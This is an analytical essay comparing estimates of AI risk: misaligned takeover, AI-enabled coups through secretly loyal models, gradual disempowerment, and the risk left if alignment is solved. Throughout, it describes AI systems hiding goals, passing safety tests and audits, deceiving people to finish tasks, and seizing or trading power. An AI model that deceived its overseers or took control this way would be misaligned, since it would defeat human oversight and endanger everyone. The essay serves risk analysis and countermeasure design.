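A coup by secretly loyal AI would look much like a misaligned takeover. In both, AI systems hide their goals, pass safety tests, spread through the government and the army, and then act together. The main difference is whether a person chose the goals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that coups are a danger whether or not alignment works. Developers who can align AI can align it to one person. If they fail without realising it, a plotter might win power with the help of systems that later take it for themselves. The exception is when AI is obviously misaligned, because few plotters would rely on systems they knew were unreliable.

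Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, hoped that this parallel would discourage plotters, because anyone who builds an AI with a hidden loyalty has shown that AI can hide its loyalties, perhaps even from its maker. He thought even a 1 in 20 chance of causing an AI takeover should deter company heads, who already have comfortable lives. Davidson replied that a company could teach its AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. But he accepted that plotters would probably have to spread their systems faster than they otherwise would, so companies that worried about misalignment might hesitate.

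Davidson also strongly expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme on their own. A company could use a huge number of AI researchers to design the deception and train a model in it, whereas a scheming model would have to work out alone how to pass tests it had never seen. If he is right, coups should make up more of the risk in the near future than later.

### Davidson's 10%

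Davidson has given the same probability in two interviews. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, he guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something". He put the risk from existing political trends, ignoring AI, at around 2%.

The show notes for the original episode, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, also mention an estimate for the next five years, but Davidson gave no number for that period and said only that he couldn't rule it out. AI might take over AI research within three years, and a few people might control superintelligent AI a year after that.

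On AXRP, he again put the chance of a coup in the United States at 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave AI takeover about the same probability. He thought it fairly likely that a small number of companies would build superintelligence and that little would restrain their leaders. He was less sure that a leader would do something as drastic as installing a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. As a rough illustration, he gave two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, which makes 16% for both. He then wondered whether his 10% was too low, because either a president or a company head could lead a coup. If each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

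Davidson gives coups and misaligned takeover the same probability, 10%, but that doesn't mean he splits existential risk evenly between them. His coup estimate is for one country, and the new regime might not last or control the rest of the world. If half of these coups led to permanent rule over the world, and every AI takeover was an existential catastrophe, coups would contribute 5 percentage points and takeovers 10, making coups a third of their combined risk.

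Other countries could raise that share. Davidson thinks the risk of an AI-enabled executive coup, in which a leader removes the remaining limits on his own power, is very large in China and Russia because their leaders already have so much power. But he notes that a dictator in a weaker country might never control much of humanity's long-term future, even if the result is terrible for the people living there.

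### Gradual disempowerment has an argument but no agreed number

Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, three months before the report on coups. People can steer society deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but the researchers put more weight on the influence people have because society needs them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people, but AI could take over much of the work and many of the decisions.

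Governments could address the economic part of this problem by, for example, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that this would weaken people's influence over their government, because they would depend on it for income while it no longer depended on their taxes.

"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a similar danger in culture. An ideology that destroys its followers has trouble surviving, because it needs living people to spread it. If AI systems could keep such an ideology going, it would no longer depend on living followers.

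The paper gives no probability of its own. It quotes Critch's 50%, which readers could easily mistake for the paper's estimate, but that figure covers only a process that ends in human extinction.

In an interview recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70% to 80%. The interview was mainly about gradual disempowerment, but his estimate covers doom from any cause, so it can't be used as the probability of doom from gradual disempowerment alone.

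### Does gradual disempowerment turn into something else?

A reader of the paper objected that if AI systems do what people tell them, somebody should still benefit. The reader thought three conditions were fairly likely to hold:

- developers can prevent their AI systems from lying or tampering with measurements in serious ways;
- powerful societies don't give AI systems strong property rights before they trust them;
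- no world war breaks out.

Under these conditions, even companies run entirely by AI would have human shareholders, who could collect the profits and spend them. Politicians could still stop policies with obviously terrible results. The reader asked for a believable story in which everyone starves while AI builds gold statues and no politician wins an election by promising to stop it. People without capital or political influence would probably lose out, which would count as power concentration. If the first condition failed, misaligned AI might gain control, which would count as misaligned takeover. In either case, gradual disempowerment might not be a separate risk.

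One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions failing completely. Even if AI systems never gained legal rights, competition could push people to let them make the decisions. The author reported having very little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing, and thought many chief executives didn't understand most of what happened in their companies. An executive who noticed a harmful practice might be unable to stop it if every competitor did the same.

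A different reader worried more about human power grabs than gradual disempowerment if alignment worked and required few resources. Someone replied that an AI that follows people's wishes won't necessarily make them wiser. A person might want to keep a cherished belief or avoid a difficult choice, and an obedient AI could respect that wish even if it led to a future the person hated. This is a good reply to the idea that a bad outcome proves the AI was misaligned, but it doesn't explain why everyone would make such mistakes. People who took better advice would presumably gain influence over those who ignored it.

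The objection seems stronger as a point about classification than as a reason to dismiss the danger. A slow loss of human influence could weaken democracy and make it easier for a dictator or a misaligned AI to take control later. The author who replied said they were interested in gradual disempowerment largely because it makes AI takeover more likely. Such cases count as gradual disempowerment if a forecaster classifies catastrophes by what started them rather than by who ends up in control.

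80,000 Hours also sees no clean distinction between power concentrating in human hands and power concentrating in AI systems. The forum post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* makes a related distinction between a world where a few actors hold most of the power and one where many actors hold it but none of them is human. Its author had no firm view on how to divide the probability between the two.

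Another commenter avoided this problem by giving a single estimate of about 40% for gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy together, compared with 20% for AI systems scheming and about 10% for a direct takeover after precautions. The commenter's main reason was that knowing about a danger often isn't enough to stop it. AI companies keep racing despite their leaders' own warnings, and governments have responded slowly to climate change.

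Dividing 40 by 50 would give the group 80% of the risk, but this treats every loss of democracy as an existential catastrophe, and democracies have collapsed and recovered before. If only a quarter of the 40 points came from outcomes permanent and drastic enough to count, the group would contribute 10 points and its share would fall to half. The commenter puts much more weight on these dangers than on takeover, but the comment doesn't give their share of existential risk.

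### New probabilities measure different things

The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a still higher probability, over 50%, that stable autocracy is the default result of current trends. It uses a simulation to argue that the chance to change course ends around 2027, but also says it is likely to be wrong in specific ways. The estimate isn't quite a forecast, because a "default" result may change if people respond to the danger.

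The new figures therefore cover quite different outcomes:

| Who gave it | Probability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 10% | An AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years |
| Commenter on gradual disempowerment | About 40% | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or loss of democracy |
| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Over 50% | Stable autocracy as the default result of current trends |
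| Duvenaud | 70% to 80% | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 |

The table shows that some people now give high estimates for these outcomes, but not that the typical estimate has risen. None of these people gave an earlier answer to the same question alongside the new one. Someone who publishes a 40% estimate in 2025 may have believed the same in 2020, when fewer people were asking. People who write about a danger are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

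### Attention has grown

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major global problems, now gives *Extreme power concentration* its "highest priority" rating but still ranks power-seeking AI takeover first. The rating reflects the size of a problem, how few people work on it and how easy it might be to solve, so a problem can rate highly without being the most likely catastrophe.

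Neglect is a large part of the case for working on AI-enabled power concentration. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent it, and even fewer doing so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public round of grants for such work, worth $4 million. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* also says that far too few people work on the problem.

People have also begun to consider coups and gradual disempowerment together. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and summarised by Qureshi, Hadshar discussed both deliberate coups and gradual processes that could concentrate power. A reader of *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* thought power concentration was at least as great a risk as AI takeover and said that people in AI safety had historically focused more on misalignment. The reader was describing a change in what the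 field discusses and didn't claim to have changed their own estimate.

### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

The clearest evidence of this growing interest is a February 2026 survey of attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on existential risk. The organisers ran the survey before the meeting and published answers from the 59 respondents who agreed to share them.

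The median respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, though most of the survey was about it, and respondents didn't divide their answers by cause.

The survey asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

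| Area of work | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures (making the future as good as possible) | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents, or 73%, wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover. Respondents leaned slightly against more work on misaligned takeover, with a mean of −0.14, but this came almost entirely from people who expected AGI later. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those with later dates leaned substantially towards less.

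These answers are weak evidence of how respondents would divide the risk. Suppose a respondent assigns 14 percentage points of risk to misaligned takeover and 3 to human takeover, with 1,000 people working on the first problem and 30 on the second. Human takeover then carries about seven times as much risk per worker, so the respondent could reasonably ask for more work on it while believing that misaligned AI is nearly five times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

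Some respondents reasoned this way. One said that all the problems needed more support and that the answers mostly reflected which were most neglected. Another wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. This respondent thought authoritarian rule deserved more attention, partly because those agencies might help bring it about.

The 25% might not include all the human takeovers that respondents had in mind. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, while others might have counted any permanent dictatorship. A respondent could therefore have been very worried about human takeover but left much of that risk out of the total.

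### Whose views did the survey measure?

A critic of the survey argued that the organisers had invited people from one part of the field and given them a reading list that promoted work on human takeover. Any reported agreement among these "leaders" would then partly reflect the list's influence, the critic said. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

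An organiser agreed that the meeting was selective. Some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and some attendees had read those memos before taking the survey. But the organiser thought many had taken the survey first, though they did not have full data to check this. The organisers had soon begun to rank memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the dangers of aligned AI received many votes, while some of the organisers' original choices did less well.

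Another commenter listed five groups whose views might be missing, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about two and a half of the five were reasonably well represented.

The resource question was also ambiguous. Some people may have asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget in which more for one problem means less for another. The critic thought this could explain the slightly negative score for misaligned takeover, which seems plausible because a few people reading the question differently could easily produce a mean so close to zero.

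These criticisms make it hard to treat the 73% as the view of the whole field, but they weaken the claim that attention has grown less. If influential people promoted human takeover as a priority and most attendees agreed, that is a sign of attention, whether the memos persuaded the attendees or they already held that view.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

To show that someone had shifted their estimate of AI risk towards power concentration or gradual disempowerment, we would need two estimates from that person, made at different times and covering the same outcomes. No such pair appears to have been published. Comparing surveys can't show a shift either, because the 2020 survey of safety researchers had no option for power concentration and the 2026 survey had no question about shares of risk.

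The estimates that can be partly compared over time don't show a general shift away from misaligned takeover. Greenblatt's probability for it barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while Christiano became much more worried about it in the near term. Neither gave a new full breakdown, so they might also have raised their estimates for other dangers.

Some safety researchers have probably changed their minds. *AI-enabled coups* and the work on gradual disempowerment describe ways AI could ruin humanity's future even if it follows instructions, and people who had thought little about those dangers had good reason to reconsider. But a new argument can also raise someone's estimate of total risk without lowering their estimate of takeover. If someone kept takeover at 20% and raised all other risks from 5% to 10%, takeover's share of the total would fall from 80% to 67%.

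### Would a human takeover be a catastrophe?

How much these dangers contribute to AI risk also depends on whether a human seizure of power would be a catastrophe. Scott Alexander expects most successful coups to turn out all right, while Davidson argued in rough notes that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a typical person does, because the two acquire their values differently. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers reward AI systems for being helpful and honest and can watch them far more closely.

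But the comparison should include only people and AI systems that would seize power, and this restriction can reverse the result. Suppose we score the values of people and AI systems, with higher scores for better values. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, so their values are better on average, but they vary more, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose also that any person or AI system scoring below −1 seizes power. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the people who seize power average about −1.5 and the AI systems that do so average about −2.8.

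Davidson thinks this effect is weaker than it looks, because an AI takeover mostly shows that developers failed to make AI respect human control, and an AI could lack that respect while still caring about many good things. A person who seizes a country is likely to be unusually selfish and perhaps vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be more competent than such a person and to avoid some enormous mistakes. He leans towards preferring an AI takeover to a human one, even after accounting for the fact that the AI seized power.

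Davidson's argument depends on AI learning roughly the values its developers intend, but he worries that companies will increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success more than kindness. One reader thought the argument would hold only if alignment was easy, and expected such training to make it harder. Others objected that AI systems trained by reward often learn goals quite different from the intended ones. The recent cases of models deceiving people to finish a task give these doubts some support. Another reader recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover.

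Some human takeovers would be worse than others. Davidson said on The Cognitive Revolution that rule by ten people would be better than rule by one, because they would have to compromise and would bring a wider range of moral views to their decisions. He also thought that rulers' competence and openness to other views mattered a great deal. A dictator who demanded complete loyalty might end up with AI advisers that agreed with every mistake.

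*Extreme power concentration* gives some reasons for hope. One is Alexander's point that a secure ruler has little reason to be brutal. Another is that AI might create so much wealth that ordinary people could live better than today's richest. One commenter argued that even a tiny amount of generosity from such a ruler could give everyone on Earth a very good life. 80,000 Hours doesn't find the hopeful case especially convincing, partly because a secure ruler would also have little reason to keep promises. It points out that the Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. AI systems could also enforce a ruler's wishes indefinitely after the ruler's death.

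Even a kind ruler could make permanent mistakes. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* compares an all-powerful ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for and never faces a challenge they didn't choose. There is no strong reason to expect such a person to become wiser. People could therefore live comfortably under a ruler who wasted most of humanity's potential. Only some forecasters would count that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

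The answer can change power concentration's share more than a moderate change in the probability of a coup. Suppose that permanent human takeover and permanent AI takeover each have a 10% chance, with no overlap and no other sources of risk:

| Human takeovers counted as catastrophes | AI takeovers counted as catastrophes | Power concentration's share |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 50% |
| Half | All | 33% |
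| One in ten | All | 9% |
| All | Half | 67% |

Alexander's view of coups would put him closer to the third row. Davidson's preference for AI takeover suggests he belongs nearer the last row, even though he considers coups and AI takeover about equally likely.

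## How much risk remains if technical alignment is solved

Solving technical alignment means that developers can reliably build AI that pursues the goals they intend. Some risk would remain, because AI systems that follow every order could still help someone seize permanent power, start a war or release a virus, and people could still gradually lose influence to them. Few people have said how much risk would remain, but readers can make a rough estimate from the figures of anyone who has published both a total risk and a probability of misaligned takeover.

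### Calculating residual risk

Residual risk is the probability of an AI-related catastrophe given that humanity avoids misaligned takeover. If T is someone's total risk and M is their probability of misaligned takeover, then

residual risk = (T − M) ÷ (1 − M)

Here T − M is the probability of a catastrophe without a takeover, and 1 − M is the probability that no takeover happens. The formula assumes that every takeover is a catastrophe.

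On Shlegeris and Greenblatt's podcast, Greenblatt put the risk of AI takeover at 35% and total risk at 50%. Out of 100 futures, 35 end in takeover and 15 of the other 65 go wrong in some other way, so his residual risk is 15 ÷ 65, or about 23%. This is higher than 15% because the 35 futures in which takeover was prevented would still face human power grabs and other dangers. If they went wrong at the same rate, about 8 of them would end in catastrophe.

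| Author | Total risk | Misaligned takeover | Residual risk | Derived or stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentham's Bulldog | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8% | Derived |
| Greenblatt | 50% | 35% | 23% | Derived |
| Alexander | 44% | 20% | 30% | Stated |
| Christiano | 46% | 22% | 31% | Derived |
| Critch (extinction only) | 85% | 35% | 77% | Derived |

Only Alexander stated his figure directly, in *My AI Opinions*.

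An estimate of residual risk can be high even if takeover makes up most of the total. Greenblatt attributes 70% of his total to takeover and Bentham's Bulldog only about 25%, yet Greenblatt's residual risk is nearly three times as high because he is also more worried about the other dangers. By Critch's estimates, preventing every loss of control would lower the chance of extinction only from 85% to 77%.

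The derived figures are even rougher than the estimates behind them. If Christiano's takeover estimate stays at 22%, the totals he might give on different days (33%, 50% or 66%) imply residual risks of 14%, 36% and 56%. If his takeover estimate rose and fell in proportion to the total, the residual risk would range only from 20% to 50%.

Small differences in estimated total risk change the residual risk most when the estimated chance of takeover is high. Soares puts the chance of takeover at 77% but gives no estimate of total risk. A total of 80% would imply a residual risk of 13%, while a total of 95% would imply 78%.

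Greenblatt's residual risk also rises if a tenth of takeovers end well and so are not counted in his 50%. Other sources then account for 18.5 points instead of 15, and dividing 18.5 by the unchanged 65% chance of no takeover gives 28%.

### Avoiding takeover without solving alignment

All of these figures describe futures without a takeover, which are not quite the same as futures in which someone solves alignment. Bentham's Bulldog's five ways to avoid a takeover show how far the two can differ. Multiplying out his numbers gives:

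| Why no takeover happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns them | 63% |
| Better methods align them | 19% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 5% |
| AI is too weak to take over | under 1% |

Alignment works in about 82 of the 97 futures without a takeover. His residual risk of 8% is an average over all 97, and the risk in the other 15 or so could be different. If the risk in those 15 were 2%, perhaps because a dictator would have no superintelligence to use, the risk in the aligned futures would be about 9%. If it were 30%, perhaps because misaligned AI had done great damage before people shut it down, the risk in the aligned futures would be about 4%.

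Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how misaligned AI might also not take over if its goals are limited. More power always helps an AI pursue a goal with no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, but it is much less useful to an AI whose only goal is to have fun tonight. Misaligned systems with limited goals could therefore be fairly safe, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say that researchers still need to test this in complex environments.

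A takeover could still happen after someone solved alignment. A company might know how to align a superintelligence but skip the work because a competitor was close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that the first AGI could be safe and a more powerful successor misaligned. If the chance of a takeover were still 3%, and the risk without a takeover stayed at Greenblatt's 23%, the total risk would be 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.23, or about 25%.

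Alignment may also be a matter of degree. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that developers may never be able to guarantee how a complex system will behave in every relevant situation, and that rare failures can add up when people use AI on a large scale. Alexander's 30% includes harm from partly misaligned AI, so it doesn't assume a full solution. Moving 8 of his 24 points of other risk to misalignment, as in the earlier example, would lower the figure to (44 − 28) ÷ (100 − 28), or 22%.

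### How obedient AI changes the other risks

Solving alignment would also change how likely the other catastrophes are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss five risks that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- takeover by misaligned AGI;
- misuse of aligned AGI, for example to dominate the world;
- a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- a series of disruptions that weakens society until it collapses;
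- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what someone wants.

They argue that solving alignment removes only the risk from misalignment. They also suggest that some of the risks may be anti-correlated, since learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic could make catastrophic misuse more likely.

A plotter needs AI that will reliably carry out a long plan. Alignment can provide that reliability, but how much this helps the plotter depends on whose goals the AI serves, a group Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. If the target is one company's leadership, everyone else is at risk, whereas a target that includes everyone whose interests matter morally would in principle leave nobody's interests out. Even then, people with enough access to the model could use the same training techniques to give it different goals.

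The risk also depends on whether an AI's goals change when its target's goals do. Under static alignment, the AI's goals match the target's now but might not later. Under dynamic alignment, they continue to match, which makes an AI takeover less likely but lets someone misusing the AI direct it through a long series of steps. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't know which kind current techniques produce.

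Developers could build an AI that resists misuse, and a highly capable one would probably succeed most of the time. However, customers may not want an assistant that refuses their requests, and safety researchers often want systems that people can correct, but people can also redirect such systems. The worst case may be an AI that is obedient enough to carry out a plot and can't reliably refuse to.

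Critch points out in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* that his second danger, an economy that gradually stops serving people, would remain even if AI systems obeyed perfectly. His high estimate of residual risk therefore depends less on progress in alignment than the other estimates do.

Aligned AI could also reduce the remaining risks by giving leaders better advice in a crisis, helping people reach agreement or refusing to help terrorists. Some of those risks would exist without advanced AI. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause in AI development, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. If these risks are independent, the combined chance is about 14%, so AI that reliably protected people from them would be very valuable.

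To show how much these effects matter, the table uses the forecaster from the first section, who puts total risk at 20% and misaligned takeover at 10%. That leaves 90 futures out of 100 without a misaligned takeover, and the table shows how many of those end in each kind of catastrophe.

| Effect of aligned AI | Misuse, including war | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Residual risk |
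|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| Doubles power concentration | 4 | 8 | 2 | 16% |
| Halves misuse and war | 2 | 4 | 2 | 9% |
| Halves gradual disempowerment | 4 | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| Doubles power concentration, halves misuse and war | 2 | 8 | 2 | 13% |

Solving technical alignment could make war more or less likely. AI that excels at finding submarines and missile launchers might convince a country that it could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The rival would then have to react to more ambiguous warnings. A country would also have more reason to start a preventive war if it expected its rival's AGI to work exactly as the rival wanted. Better advice might prevent such mistakes, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that technical progress alone can produce an agreement between the United States and China. Laws and institutions take time to change, especially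 in democracies.

A published figure may already account for help from AI, so adjusting it again could count that help twice. A reader of Christiano's estimates pointed out that people would "go crazy" only after gaining access to a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. The probability Christiano gives this danger may therefore be the risk he expects to remain after AI has helped.

### What a successful coup would suggest about alignment

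One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that if someone did seize a country with AI, it would be good news about alignment, because an AI capable of taking over a country would have done so on that person's instructions and handed them the power instead of keeping it.

This is an argument about updating on evidence, so it helps to put numbers on it. Suppose people give alignment a 65% chance of working. If it works, half of all coup attempts leave the plotter in charge. If it doesn't, only 10% do, because the attempt fails or the AI keeps the power. Suppose also that attempts are equally common in both cases. After a coup that leaves a human in charge, the probability that alignment works is

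(0.65 × 0.5) ÷ (0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.1) = 90%

Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might find it useful to leave a human apparently in charge for a while. If it did this 30% of the time instead of 10%, the estimated probability of alignment given a coup would fall to 76%. The commenter also argued that a world that had failed to prevent a coup, which almost nobody wants, had probably neglected basic alignment work too. If that lowered the starting probability of alignment to 40%, the estimate would be 53%, so the coup would still be evidence for alignment but not very reassuring.

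If the first commenter is right, successful coups mostly happen in futures where misaligned AI would not have taken over, so they make up a larger share of residual risk than of total risk. For example, if all of them fell within Greenblatt's 65 futures without a takeover, an overall 10% chance of a successful coup would become about 15% within those futures.

Attempted coups could also increase the risk of misaligned takeover. A plotter might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass safety audits, deploy it in the army without proper safeguards, and follow the AI's plans without fully understanding them. A misaligned AI could also offer power to ambitious people in exchange for influence. One commenter compared this to the conquistadors' use of divide and rule.

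Solving alignment would turn some of these takeovers into successful human coups. In the variant of the Reeves story where misaligned AI discards its human leader, loyal AI would have left him in power. The forecaster put 2 of her 10 percentage points for takeover on such cases. If alignment only changes who wins in those 2 futures, and the other 8 avoid takeover but face her usual residual risk of 11%, then about 13 of her 100 futures still end in catastrophe.

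### When many people have aligned AI

A coup usually requires one group to have much better AI than everyone else. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd considers what would happen if aligned AI spread widely. He expects the first AGIs to take orders from whoever runs the project, because the people in charge like power and because an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build and correct than one that acts on the values of all humanity.

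Herd doubts that the first owners of AGI would stop everyone else from building it. They would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch the world for new ones. That could fail or lead to nuclear war, and they might not dare to try. If they didn't stop the others, AGI that can improve itself would spread until someone told their AGI to hide, become more capable and take over. The first to do this would probably win, so even an owner who didn't want to rule the world would have a reason to act before someone else did.

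Herd gives no probability, but a simple model shows why the number of owners matters. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering a successful takeover, independently of the others. With five owners, the chance of at least one takeover in fifty years is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or 22%. With a hundred owners, it is over 99%.

One reader thought the argument contradicted itself, because if the first attacker wins, the first owner of AGI should be able to stop everyone else without much difficulty. Someone replied that this was true, but that stopping everyone else might still be dangerous and bloody, and people might keep putting it off while the harm grew.

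Other readers questioned the advantage of striking first. One thought biotechnology came closest to giving attackers such an advantage and was much less convinced about other fields. Another expected every AI owner to have superhuman advice, including a warning that treating the situation as winner-takes-all would probably end in disaster. A third thought people were more likely to hand decisions over to AI peacefully than to fight one another with it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a related danger, in which those who don't put power first lose influence to those who do, even if the AI is aligned.

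After this discussion, Herd still thought that humanity could survive with a few governments controlling a handful of superintelligent systems, but not indefinitely. His main hope was that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger and agree to stop others from building more. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a world with many owners of aligned AI would be stable. It is weaker as a forecast of catastrophe, because catastrophe would follow only if attackers had a large advantage and at least one owner used it before anyone found a better arrangement.

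### Who chooses the goals

People would still have to decide what to do with aligned AI, even if nobody fought over it. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* points out that any method for making AI pursue the flourishing of all would work just as well for other goals, so a person or group would have to choose the goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that aligned superintelligence could heavily concentrate power, and lists human misuse and mass unemployment among the problems that would remain even if researchers quickly solved alignment.

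In an online exchange about which problems would remain once alignment was solved, one participant listed factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the loss of meaningful work. Another thought most of these would be solved if AI acted on what people would want after learning the facts and thinking carefully, and that the main question would then be whose values counted. The first participant replied that many people might not want to change their views at all. They said most people seem content with factory farming, for example, and that leaving the decision to them would be a tyranny of the majority over animals.

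Disagreements like this can change residual risk more than any of the adjustments above, because they affect which futures count as catastrophes. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it, but only a 20% chance that it will also look like one to people today. The earlier invented example based on Greenblatt's views gave a 52% probability to futures in which humans keep control but waste most of their resources. Counting all of these as existential catastrophes would make the residual risk 52 ÷ 65, or 80%.

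## How the division affects what authors recommend

Authors who divide AI risk in similar ways often recommend different things, and some who divide it very differently recommend the same things. A recommendation also depends on tractability (how much a given effort would reduce a risk) and neglect (how few people already work on it).

### Critch's healthcare company

Critch comes closest to acting on his division. He attributes 50 percentage points of extinction risk to an economy that gradually stops serving people and 35 to loss of control, and he spends most of his time on the economic risk. His company, Healthcare Agents, collects patients' medical records in one place, researches their health questions with AI and helps them prepare for doctor's appointments.

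Critch's recommendation addresses extinction indirectly. He wants to strengthen industries that exist to serve people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, before machines stop depending on human customers. Profitable firms in those industries would have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He hopes humanity could influence regulators in its own favour, as special interests often do now.

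His figures support this choice more strongly than the ratio of 50 to 35 alone would. By his estimates, 77% of futures without loss of control end in extinction anyway, so preventing one percentage point of loss of control lowers total extinction risk by only about 0.23 points. Cutting the probability of loss of control by a hundredth of its value would therefore remove 0.08 points of extinction risk, while the same proportional cut in the slower danger would remove 0.5 points, about six times as much.

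Critch stresses how neglected a problem is. He thinks loss of control gets far more attention than it did when he began working on it, though he still spends one to one and a half days a week on it. He also believes he is good at anticipating problems five years ahead, and he would find it worthwhile to help patients even if humanity did not survive. Someone with those reasons could make the same choice while dividing the risk quite differently.

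Tractability is the weak point. One reader asked how human-serving industries could keep their legal protection without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that people must keep some such power to survive, and that patients have influence as healthcare's final customers. That answer explains why the goal matters but not how a company would achieve it. Another reader argued that machines can multiply so fast that anything specific to humans would soon be small enough to ignore. A third suggested expanding the laws that reserve certain tasks for qualified people, such as doctors and auditors, which seems more direct. Healthcare is already an enormous industry, and one more firm probably changes very little. Work on loss of control may well be more than six times as effective for the same effort, which would make it the better choice.

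### Countermeasures to a coup

Davidson gives AI takeover and a US coup about the same probability, so tractability explains his work on coups better than his division of the risk does. In *AI-enabled coups*, he, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that countermeasures could reduce the risk "to very low levels" if work on them starts now. They expect many leaders to seize power only if an easy opportunity comes up. Safeguards that a determined plotter could remove might therefore still prevent most attempts.

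Their main proposals are:

- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty.
- **Divided military control.** Armies buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person commands enough of it for a coup. Either different officers control small groups of weapons, or several people have to approve orders to a large group.
- **Audits for secret loyalties.** Outside auditors examine a model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it.
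- **Security against insiders.** Companies divide model development among separate teams and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so that people can detect tampering even by the chief executive.

Auditors need a lot of access to detect a model's hidden objective. In one experiment that Davidson and his co-authors cite, teams with access to the training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

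They also want more people to have access to powerful AI, though how many depends on what it can do:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | At first, only people who secure critical systems |
| AI research | AI company employees and auditors |
| Strategy and general advice | Usually the public |

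Some of these measures could just move power from one group to another. Hadshar gave two examples in the interview that Qureshi summarised. Audits would prevent a well-meaning company from planting a secret loyalty that would let it disable its systems if a government misused them. Government oversight makes a company coup harder, but it also gives officials more control over AI. If a measure takes 2 points off the risk of a company coup and adds 1.5 to the risk of a government coup, it removes only half a point overall. Hadshar therefore leans towards measures that help people understand what is happening, such as AI fact-checking tools and access to the best models for legislators, judges and investigative journalists.

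### Control against distribution

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes the main conflict between remedies as one between control and distribution. Control means restricting who can use the best models or read the research behind them. Distribution means giving many people access and making companies and governments disclose how they use AI. People who fear terrorists have a reason to want control, and people who fear a small ruling group have a reason to want distribution, but each remedy can make the other danger worse.

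Barak rejects both extremes but leans towards distribution. He accepts restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. For example, models that refuse questions about biological weapons can allow time to develop better defences. But he opposes keeping the best models for AI companies and national security agencies. He argues that their uses are the riskiest, so a model reliable enough to train its successor should be safe enough for the public with strong monitoring. To show how monitoring could deter misuse, he imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would risk a refusal but not detection. This argument is weaker for a terrorist who doesn't mind being caught afterwards.

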